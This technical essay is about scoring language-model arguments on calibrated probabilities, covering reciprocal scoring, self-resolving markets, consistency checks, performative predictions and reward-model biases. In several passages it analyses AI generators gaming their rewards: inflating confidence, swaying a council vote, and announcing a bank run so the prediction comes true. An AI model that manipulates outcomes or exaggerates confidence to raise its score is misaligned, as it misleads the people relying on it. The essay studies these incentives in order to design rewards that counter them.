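The two scored groups did equally well on the first measure, and scoring on outcomes was slightly better on the second (p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on the real outcomes. The experiment shows that people will work as hard to match a panel with good incentives as to match the facts, but not what happens when two groups have only each other to match.

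The second study did use two such groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, because the United States did not adopt the policies in the form described. The forecasts that assumed no new policy can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Skilled groups can agree and still share a large error, and reciprocal scoring rewards the agreement.

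Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also reward low effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Zero is an easy answer to agree on, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious work. Once everyone has settled on one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their own answer. The easy answers are no longer stable if everybody knows that at least one participant always does the work. Private information is another problem, since a forecaster gains nothing by using an article that the other group will never see. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

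These problems would probably be worse with language models. Two copies of one model learned from the same text and are likely to make the same mistakes, so they could earn high rewards without being right. A developer could instead recreate the conditions of the first experiment by using a panel of people or different models and scoring their answers on claims that resolve soon. If the panelists don't know which claims those are, they have a reason to take the claims about 2040 seriously too.

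Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. Scoring insight would bring the method closer to scoring arguments themselves, but no later outcome could reveal an error that the raters share.

### Claims that never resolve

No record will ever show whether traffic was the main reason why shoppers left. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for such questions. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from b to q earns

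r ln(q / b) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − b))

This is the expected log reward against a baseline if the claim is true with probability r. Suppose the market opens at 50%, the first forecaster says 60%, the second says 40%, and the last of many says 75%, so r is 0.75. The first forecaster earns 0.08 and the second loses 0.20. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people come after them.

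Those later forecasters are essential. If the final forecaster relied heavily on one earlier forecast, the person who made it could score better by exaggerating, because confident agreement scores higher than uncertain agreement. With no baseline subtracted, two people who agree on 90% score −0.33 each, and two who agree on 50% score −0.69. Hiding the earlier forecast would not help, because the earlier forecaster would then move towards what everyone already believed. In the proposed market, enough new evidence arrives between the two forecasts to outweigh the influence of the first.

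Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best policy for each forecaster, provided that the others are honest too. The proof needs five assumptions:

- All forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and they know this about each other.
- They start from the same prior probabilities.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so others can work out the evidence from the forecast.
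- Given the truth, each forecaster's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

The market has other stable patterns besides honest reporting. Everyone could repeat the opening forecast, though they would earn nothing because nobody would have improved on it. They could also all swap "true" and "false". Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market, and they describe experiments with related methods as having mixed results. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* expresses scepticism about a simpler idea, an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price, and calls such a market a bubble without any underlying value.

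For language models, the fourth assumption is the hardest to meet. Twenty copies of a model that have read the same article about Mill Street provide only one piece of evidence. The developer could give each copy different documents, but the evidence still isn't independent if all the documents draw on the same survey of shoppers. The method also assumes that the claim has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. The market would still produce a price for "a pleasant street matters more than drivers' convenience", but that price would measure only what the forecasters expect each other to say.

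### Probabilities that contradict each other

We can detect some errors without knowing the outcome, because the probabilities can't all be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigned the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. The paper tests ten consistency rules. The table applies four of them to Mill Street, where A is "the street will still be free of cars in 2040" and B is "it will have fewer than five empty shops in 2040".

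| Rule | Probabilities that break it |
|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | A 60%, not A 50% |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A | A 60%, A and B 65% |
| "A and B" equals A times "B if A" | A 60%, B if A 50%, A and B 40% |
| A is the average of its probabilities with and without some other event | Visits rise in the first year 70%; A if they rise 80%; A if they don't 30%; A 50% |

A bettor could profit from any of these. For the second row, suppose the generator buys and sells tickets at its stated probabilities, and each ticket pays a dollar if its claim comes true. The bettor buys the ticket for A at 60 cents, sells the one for "A and B" at 65 cents, and keeps the 5-cent difference. Whenever "A and B" comes true, the dollar from the first ticket covers the dollar owed on the second.

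Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market based on the log reward. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for a claim and its negation give a score of 0.01, while 89% and 1% give 0.06. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near certainty.

They compared forecasts from eight models with known outcomes. The less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between overall inconsistency and squared error was 0.62 when inconsistency was measured by the bettor's profit and 0.85 when it was measured by a second method based on sampling. The third rule in the table was the most informative, with a correlation of 0.92 using the bettor's profit. The negation rule was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but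 −0.36 on questions written from news reports. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the overall pattern.

A generator can be consistent without being accurate, however. One that states 50% for every claim and its negation satisfies the first rule. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions by betting its answers against each other. It became more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but neither its consistency on the other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

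Consistency checks are therefore more useful alongside a real score than on their own. The last row of the table shows how they can connect a late claim to an early one. Given the other three figures, the probability of A should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. The generator can't freely adjust the 70% to make the other figures fit, because the pedestrian counter will test it within a year of the closure, but the 80% and the 30% will remain untested until 2040.

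### Claims that depend on a decision

The claim that visits will rise if the council closes the street has an outcome only if the council closes it. If it doesn't, the usual solution is to cancel the claim and give a reward of zero. This is harmless unless the generator can affect the vote, in which case cancellation gives it an incentive to do so. The table assumes that the claim has a 70% chance of being true after a closure and that the baseline is 50%.

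| Reward | Average if the council closes the street | If it does not | The generator gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | 0 | Keeping the street open |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.49 | 0 | Closing it |
| Brier against the baseline | 0.04 | 0 | Closing it |

None of these preferences has anything to do with whether the closure is a good idea.

An adviser can also gain by lying about the alternative. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. An expert knows that the true figure for solar is one third and agrees with the figure for wind. If the expert reports both truthfully, the company chooses wind, the solar forecast becomes void, and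 the expert has not improved the only forecast that is scored. If the expert reports solar truthfully but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert is then rewarded for correcting the solar forecast, by (1/3 − 2/3)² = 0.11 on average under the Brier reward against a baseline. The lie about wind is not penalised because that forecast is now void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same trick in a market on which of two candidates a manager should hire.

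The company can remove the incentive to lie by making its decision partly random. Suppose it chooses the option that looks better 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and divides the expert's reward by the probability of the option it chose. If wind looks better, the expert is rewarded for solar only one time in 20, but the reward is 20 times as large. On average, the expert earns the same as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives this as the general result for such rules. An honest expert now earns 0.11. An expert who lies about wind earns 0.11 for solar but loses 0.16 for wind, whichever option the company tends to prefer.

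The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the expert is to have a strict incentive to be honest about every option. The company can choose the worse option less often, but the rewards then become more erratic, since at a 1% chance it has to multiply them by 100. A council would probably not be willing to decide on a street closure by lottery, even a heavily weighted one.

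A decision maker can avoid the lottery in two ways. Chen and colleagues show that tying a single expert's pay to the result can often produce an honest recommendation, but the decision maker then gives up the separate probabilities for each option. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable that is related to each option but unaffected by the choice. For Mill Street, that might be the number of visits in a similar town that has already committed to closing its high street, though the score becomes less relevant the more the two towns differ.

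*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers who have a stake in which option is chosen. A generator assigned to argue one side poses a similar problem. The paper's scoring rules compensate the adviser for any loss from forecasting honestly, so setting them requires knowing how large the adviser's stake is.

Training on past decisions avoids the incentive to steer, because no text written today can change how another town voted years ago. But it teaches the generator what usually happens after a closure, which may differ from what the closure causes. For example, councils may close the streets that were already attracting more pedestrians. Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to explain the difference. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so an honest forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without,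 while believing that mandates save lives. For the pandemic study, Karger and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately, with all else equal. That question has no outcome, so they needed reciprocal scoring.

### Claims that the argument can make true

The claim that the council will vote for the closure resolves quickly and clearly, but the argument may influence the vote. Proper scoring rules were not designed for this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

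If a generator honestly states a probability p, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). When the vote is evenly balanced, that is −0.25. If the generator's text makes the closure either 90% or 10% likely, the expected reward rises to −0.09, so the generator benefits from making the outcome more certain in either direction. Scoring against a 50% baseline does not remove this incentive, because the expected reward still rises from zero to 0.16, the same gain the generator would get for discovering something the crowd did not know. With the correctness reward added, the expected reward is p², so the generator gains only by making its own prediction more likely to come true.

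These calculations assume that the generator honestly reports the resulting probability, which it may not do. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies performative predictions, which change the probability of the event they predict. A prediction is honest in this setting if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

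In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI states q, the chance of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The prediction is honest at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares these with two dishonest predictions under the Brier reward.

| Prediction | Actual chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier reward |
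|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast overstates the risk and makes a run almost inevitable, whereas the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

Smaller effects distort forecasts too. Suppose the honest figure for the vote is 70%, and each percentage point the generator adds to it raises the chance of the closure by 0.2 points. The generator then scores best on average by stating 77%, which makes the actual chance 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for this kind of influence, the error can reach half the strength of the effect, or ten points for an effect this strong. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the errors were of a similar size.

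Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but for a narrower model of how predictions affect events.

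Changing the training is more promising. The problem arises because the generator gets credit for the effect of its own prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that treat the chance of the event as fixed while improving the prediction, then measure the chance again and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these procedures lead to honest predictions. If several predictions would be honest, the starting point determines which one the model reaches, so training doesn't reward the model for preferring a bank run.

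A developer could do something similar by having the generator write several arguments about the vote, giving the council only one, and training on the others. The council would never see the arguments used in training, so their scores could not benefit from any influence on the vote. Training on past events has the same advantage. The risk is greatest when a generator's output is widely read and the developer trains it on live events, using the texts that people saw. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the open problems for forecasting with language models.

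### Which substitute to use

| Kind of claim | Best available substitute | When not to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves in decades | A later forecast by a panel that is also scored on claims that resolve soon, plus consistency checks | The panel and the generator are likely to share the same errors |
| Has a true answer that nobody can observe | A self-resolving market, as an experiment only | The forecasters have all read the same evidence |
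| Depends on a decision | Past decisions elsewhere, or a proxy that resolves whatever the council decides | The reader wants to know what the decision would cause |
| May come true because of the argument | Real outcomes, but only for arguments that nobody involved has read | The unread arguments closely resemble a published one |
| Value judgement | None | |

If a claim fits more than one row, the developer has to deal with each problem separately. "If the council closes the street, it will still be free of cars in 2040" is conditional and resolves late. A panel could forecast it next year, but if the council has rejected the closure by then, the panel will be forecasting something that can no longer happen.

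## Combining the score with overall quality ratings

Scoring rules compare stated confidence with outcomes, so they don't measure whether the case for closing Mill Street answers the councillor's question, whether a stranger could follow it, or whether it leaves out the bus passengers. Adding a quality rating to the score can cover these qualities, but people and reward models both tend to mark down expressions of doubt. A careless combination therefore rewards the generator for the same overconfidence that the scoring rule penalises.

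### Accurate but thin

The closest evidence on such mixtures comes from training for factual accuracy, where rewarding accuracy alone produces poor texts. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model learned to write short answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding detail as well still let the model score well with facts that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

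The final reward has three terms. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them,

Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and quality. As Amatya and colleagues point out, even the first term favours longer answers of equal accuracy: one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. With all three terms, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average over six sets of questions, the answers contained 23% more supported facts, and the judge liked them at least as much as before.

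Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce this result, though they had only a tenth of the original training budget. In their run, accuracy on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They also retrained FLAME, a method whose developers had reported that it improved factual accuracy without reducing helpfulness. They reproduced the accuracy improvement, but the answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of an ordinarily trained model, against 51.2% in the original paper. A third method, built for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word.

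Adding a second reward term can also create a new fault. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), rewarding factual accuracy alone made a model's written reasons repetitive. When the researchers added a reward for varied vocabulary, the model left its reasons unfinished. Later designs use more terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adds a preference model's rating, a format reward and a length penalty to its reward for factual accuracy. These methods show that rewarding outcomes alone is not enough, but because none of them scores a stated confidence, they don't show how adding a quality rating affects the confidence a model states.

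### How ratings treat doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested a freely available reward model on questions about capital cities. Each question was paired with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", so correctness could not affect the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

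In the human choices used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). People apparently don't reward emphasis but mildly dislike doubt, and this mild dislike became a heavy penalty in the reward model.

A generator trained on such ratings might therefore drop its probabilities before it started to inflate them. Giving −1 to any claim without a number prevents this in most cases. An honest 70% scores −0.21 on average, so omitting the number benefits the generator only if it raises the rating by more than 0.79. The rule is useful because readers tend to treat claims without a stated confidence as certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements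 that began with something like "I'm certain".

Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark and the one Zhou and colleagues used. Some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and others were direct. All five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

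These were short answers with hedges in words, and an argument containing "(70%)" may be rated higher or lower. A developer can test this by changing only the stated confidences in a sample of arguments and having the reward model rate both versions. Suppose a text is rated 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its main claim is at 60%, and 0.66 when the same claim is at 80%. The rating rises by 0.04 when confidence rises by 0.2, which is a bonus of 0.2 per unit of confidence.

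### What the bonus does to the number

Adding this bonus, c, to the Brier reward distorts the stated probability in the same way as an advocate's gain from swaying a judge, although here nobody has assigned the generator a side. The generator does best by stating p + c/2, because exaggerating further loses more Brier reward than it adds to the rating. With c = 0.2, the generator again does best by stating 80% when it believes 70%.

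The shift is the same for every claim until the stated confidence reaches 100%. A reader who knew c could subtract ten points from a stated 80%, but could not recover the original confidence from a stated 100%, which might stand for 90% or 99%. The log reward works better because its penalty for exaggeration grows near certainty. Under this reward, the best figure to state, q, satisfies q = p + cq(1 − q).

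| Honest probability | Best figure, Brier reward | Best figure, log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% |
| 97% | 100% | 97.5% |

Giving the Brier reward more weight also helps. Multiplying its weight by five reduces the shift from ten points to two, but it also cuts the rating's influence over relevance and clarity to a fifth of what it was. The scale of the rating matters for the same reason. If a developer adds ratings from 1 to 10 without rescaling them, and raters give only one more point to a stated confidence of 100% than to one of 0%, c is 1. Stating 100% confidence then earns the highest combined score for every claim with at least an even chance of being true.

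### Convincing reasons and accurate forecasts

This kind of distortion might be worth accepting if ratings otherwise identified sound reasoning well. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether they do, using explanations that forecasters had written for the Good Judgment Project. In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed some of these explanations to other forecasters who had already worked on the same questions. These readers rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting habits, without seeing the writer's probability.

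The researchers kept 5,190 texts with at least three ratings each. They measured accuracy by how much lower the squared error of the writer's forecast was than that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, which is the Brier reward against a baseline. For comparison, GPT-4o marked each text 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 features, such as the use of past cases, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. A statistical model fitted to earlier seasons combined the marks into one score.

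They repeated the comparison on a newer experiment with 42,809 texts about questions that resolved in summer 2025. Readers in that experiment rated how helpful a text was for updating their own forecast.

| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | Features scored by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters' averages | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Newer experiment, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
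| Newer experiment, forecasters' averages | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Luck keeps all the correlations for single forecasts low. In a related test on the tournament data, even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Still, a correlation of 0.07 is very low for ratings by careful readers who know the subject.

Length explains much of the problem. The square root of a text's word count correlated at 0.62 with its rating but at −0.03 with its accuracy. Raters also largely overlooked extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the other features were taken into account. The ratings could still identify the worst texts. Accuracy rose with the rating within the bottom third, but not within the middle or top third.

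The newer experiment is more encouraging. Ratings of single texts did slightly better than the model-scored features, and they separated good texts from both average and bad ones. Asking whether a text helped the reader forecast may be better than asking whether it followed a checklist. But the forecasters, the questions and the form of the forecasts also differed, and the features were at a disadvantage because their statistical model was fitted to the old tournament. Length again correlated with high ratings (0.53).

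A developer could use the model-scored features as the quality rating, since they cost only about $400 for 55,463 texts. However, Karvetski and colleagues found that these features are associated with accuracy in texts by people who were not trying to score well on them. A generator rewarded for mentioning past cases could learn to mention them without using them in its reasoning.

### Correcting the rating

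In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the preference for confidence from the ratings. They first attached different confidence scores to two copies of the same response and confirmed that reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. One of their remedies retrains the reward model on such copies to prefer high confidence on responses that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected.

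Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the confidence before the model rates the response, then adjusts the rating R:

Reward = R + 2(R − M)(q − 0.5)

M is a running average of recent ratings. Both remedies are appealing for arguments because neither needs a correct answer or an outcome. However, the adjusted reward is not a proper score, because it is linear in q. If a text's rating is 0.3 above average, stating 70% adds 0.12 and stating 100% adds 0.30. The generator therefore does best by stating 100% for every text that the reward model rates above average and 0% for every text that it rates below average.

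The experiments show some of this weakness. When a Llama model answered common-sense questions directly, the adjusted reward gave an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.17 after ordinary training on ratings. The model's average confidence had come down to about the right level, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On questions about popular misconceptions, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong, ECE fell only from 0.43 to 0.35.

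Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations. They took the difference between the average activations for hedged and direct answers, treated it as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activations for everything the model rated. All five models became fairer to hedged answers, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. A similar edit for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence had mixed results. The correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could pick the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A developer would therefore have to tune the edit for each reward model.

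The method could not remove the tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could otherwise pick the right answer picked the user's instead in 24% to 63% of cases. An argument for renewing the lease might therefore earn a higher rating just because the shopkeeper had mentioned wanting to stay.

### Keeping the rating away from the number

It is safer to arrange the rewards so that the rating cannot respond to the stated confidence at all.

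| Arrangement | Is honesty the best policy? | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rating of the full text | No | The numbers, by c/2 |
| Add a rating of the text without its numbers | Yes | The wording |
| Finish the text, then ask for confidence | Yes | The choice of claims |
| Require a minimum rating | Yes, if the rater sees neither numbers nor outcomes | Quality above the minimum |
| Multiply the rating by 1 − (q − a)² | Yes, under the same conditions and if ratings are positive | The incentive on low-rated texts, and the choice of claims |

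A program can delete every probability before the rater sees the text. The rating then depends only on the wording, so for any given wording the generator maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it believes. But the rater may still prefer confident wording, so the generator could learn to write "visits will certainly rise (55%)". *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes an imaginary model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions, gets 35 right, and phrases every answer as plain fact. Its prose is misleading even though its numbers are perfectly calibrated. To prevent this, the program should also delete words like "certainly" and "perhaps", or the developer can also score a reader's forecast, which depends on the prose.

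In the design that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used for trivia, the generator finishes the text before attaching probabilities, and the scoring rule trains only those probabilities. The text is then trained only by the quality rating. A generator that overrates street closures would therefore learn from outcomes to lower its probabilities, but it would keep making the same claims.

The developer can give the score only to texts that pass a minimum quality rating. A text that fails should receive −1, the worst possible score. The Brier reward is never above zero, so if failed texts received zero, the generator would do best by writing badly on purpose. If the rater can see the stated confidence levels, the generator will also raise them, but only as far as needed to pass.

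The tournament results of Karvetski and colleagues favour using the rating only as a minimum requirement, because human ratings there were informative about the worst texts but almost uninformative about the rest. Above the minimum, a rating would mostly have rewarded length. However, a text that barely passes earns as much for quality as an excellent one, and in reinforcement learning the generator can't learn about quality from a group of texts that all pass.

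**Multiplying.** If R does not depend on q, the expected reward is

R × (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²)

which is highest at q = p as long as R is positive. Many reward models give negative scores, like the −1.86 for hedged openings. A negative R turns the incentive round, and the generator then does best by stating the figure furthest from the truth. Ratings therefore have to be rescaled to lie above zero.

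Even then, multiplying the rating by the score weakens the incentive to state honest confidence in poor texts. Stating 95% instead of an honest 70% lowers the average result by 0.056 in a text rated 0.9, but by only 0.013 in one rated 0.2. Multiplying also favours safe claims. An argument rated 0.8 whose main claim has an even chance of being true gets 0.60 on average, while one rated 0.65 whose main claim has a 99% chance of being true gets 0.64. Multiplying the rating by a score measured against a baseline would remove the advantage of safe claims. But that score can be negative, so an overconfident generator would lose less by writing worse.

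Multiplying the score by the rating also fails if the rater sees the stated probabilities. Suppose the rating R is 0.5 + 0.2q, where q is the stated probability. A generator whose honest probability is 70% then does best by stating about 82%, slightly more than if the developer added the same rating to the score.

The timing of the rating matters as well. Suppose a rater reads the argument after the pedestrian counts are out, and gives it 0.9 if visits rose and 0.6 if they didn't. Multiplication then gives more weight to the cases in which the claim came true, and the best figure for an honest 70% becomes

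0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78

A rater who knows more about Mill Street than the generator has a similar effect, even before the counts are out. A minimum rating does too, if true claims are more likely to pass. Adding the rating avoids this problem because the rating then doesn't change the weight given to each outcome. With either of the other two arrangements, the developer should ask the rater about relevance and clarity and leave truth to the scoring rule.

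### Picking the better of two arguments

DPO reinforces the better of two texts, no matter how much better it is. So if the Brier reward decides which text is better, DPO rewards exaggerated confidence even when no rater is involved.

Suppose two writers both believe that visits have a 70% chance of rising by at least 10%. Writer A states 70% and writer B states 75%. B wins whenever visits rise that much, although B's average score is slightly worse. A could respond with 76%, and so on until both state 100% and their scores average −0.30.

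| | Visits rise | Visits do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's Brier reward (states 70%) | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| B's Brier reward (states 75%) | −0.0625 | −0.5625 | −0.2125 |
| A's chance if the better score wins | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| A's chance in a weighted lottery | 48.6% | 53.6% | 50.1% |

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score should typically push their probabilities towards zero or one. People do adjust their forecasts to win in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entries as well as the games and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top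 five.

Comparing the writers on several claims makes exaggeration less likely to win. Over ten independent claims like this one, always stating 75% beats always stating 70% only 38% of the time. But the claims in one argument are rarely independent, and a developer who briefly tests many generators and keeps the best may still select one that exaggerated and got lucky.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking one winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a writer a higher chance of winning. With two writers, A's chance is one half plus half the difference between the two Brier rewards, as in the last row of the table. This chance increases linearly with A's own score, so A does best by being honest whatever B does. A developer could use the lottery to label pairs of arguments for training,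 but the signal would be weak. Even against a rival who states 95%, the honest writer wins only 53% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, without picking a winner. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes a rule that pays each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so each still does best by reporting honestly. GRPO does almost the same when it subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward. With four texts in a group, the result is three quarters of what Kilgour and Gerchak's rule would give.

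Dividing the rewards after scoring can make a proper scoring rule improper. Witkowski and colleagues show that this happens when each score is divided by the sum of all the scores, because the sum depends on the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found the same kind of fault in GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and Ye and colleagues add that this division doesn't always produce overconfidence. With several possible outcomes, it can also spread a forecast's probability more evenly or move probability from one outcome to another.

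Adding a quality rating to the sum reduces this fault but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with forecasts of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the division moved the favoured probability from 70% to 81%. If the developer adds ratings that are unrelated to the forecasts and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the total rewards have a similar spread whether or not the event happens, and the favoured probability falls back to 73%. But the division then also makes the Brier reward count for less on prompts where the ratings vary more, which is another reason to leave the division out.

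## Checking that the generator is calibrated and still says something

The reward can rise during training because the generator's stated confidence has become more accurate or because the generator has switched to easier claims. Before accepting a trained generator, an evaluator should therefore compare it with the version from before training, running both on new prompts and waiting for their claims to resolve. Passing any one of the tests below does not guarantee passing the next.

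### The reliability diagram

The evaluator sorts the settled claims into groups of similar confidence and plots one point per group, with the average stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. A calibrated generator's points lie close to the diagonal. If 60% of the claims stated at 80% confidence come true, their point lies 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

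Unlike ECE, the diagram shows the direction of the errors. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the generator's probabilities are too high, perhaps because its training questions came from news reports, which cover events that happened more than events that didn't. If the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, which is a typical result of GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

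The choice of groups can hide errors. Suppose 40 of 50 claims stated at 71% confidence are true, and so are 35 of 50 stated at 79%. In a single group from 70% to 80%, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. If the evaluator splits the group at 75%, the ECE is 0.09.

Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps in different groups add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated generator would have an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 claims spread evenly over ten groups, and about 0.03 on 1,000 claims.

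*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends using isotonic regression to choose the groups automatically, so that nobody can pick flattering ones. Isotonic regression orders the claims by stated confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of true claims falls as confidence rises. In the example, it would merge the two groups, which shows that the generator's 79% deserves no more trust than its 71%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also prefers isotonic regression to hand-picked groups, and fits it on different claims from those being assessed.

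### Calibration and discrimination

Even with well-chosen groups and plenty of claims, a generator can have an ECE of zero and still give the reader very little information. Each of these three invented generators makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true.

| Generator | Claims | ECE | Calibration error | Discrimination | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 70% (70 true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
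| B | 50 at 90% (45 true), 50 at 50% (25 true) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 50 at 100% (45 true), 50 at 60% (25 true) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

A and B both have an ECE of zero, but only B separates likely claims from less likely ones. The squared error reflects this because, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, it splits into three parts:

Mean squared error = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

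The calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated confidence and its share of true claims, averaged over all claims. Discrimination is the average squared gap between a group's share of true claims and the overall share. For B, this gap is 0.2 in both groups, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) combines discrimination and uncertainty into one part, called refinement, which is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B.

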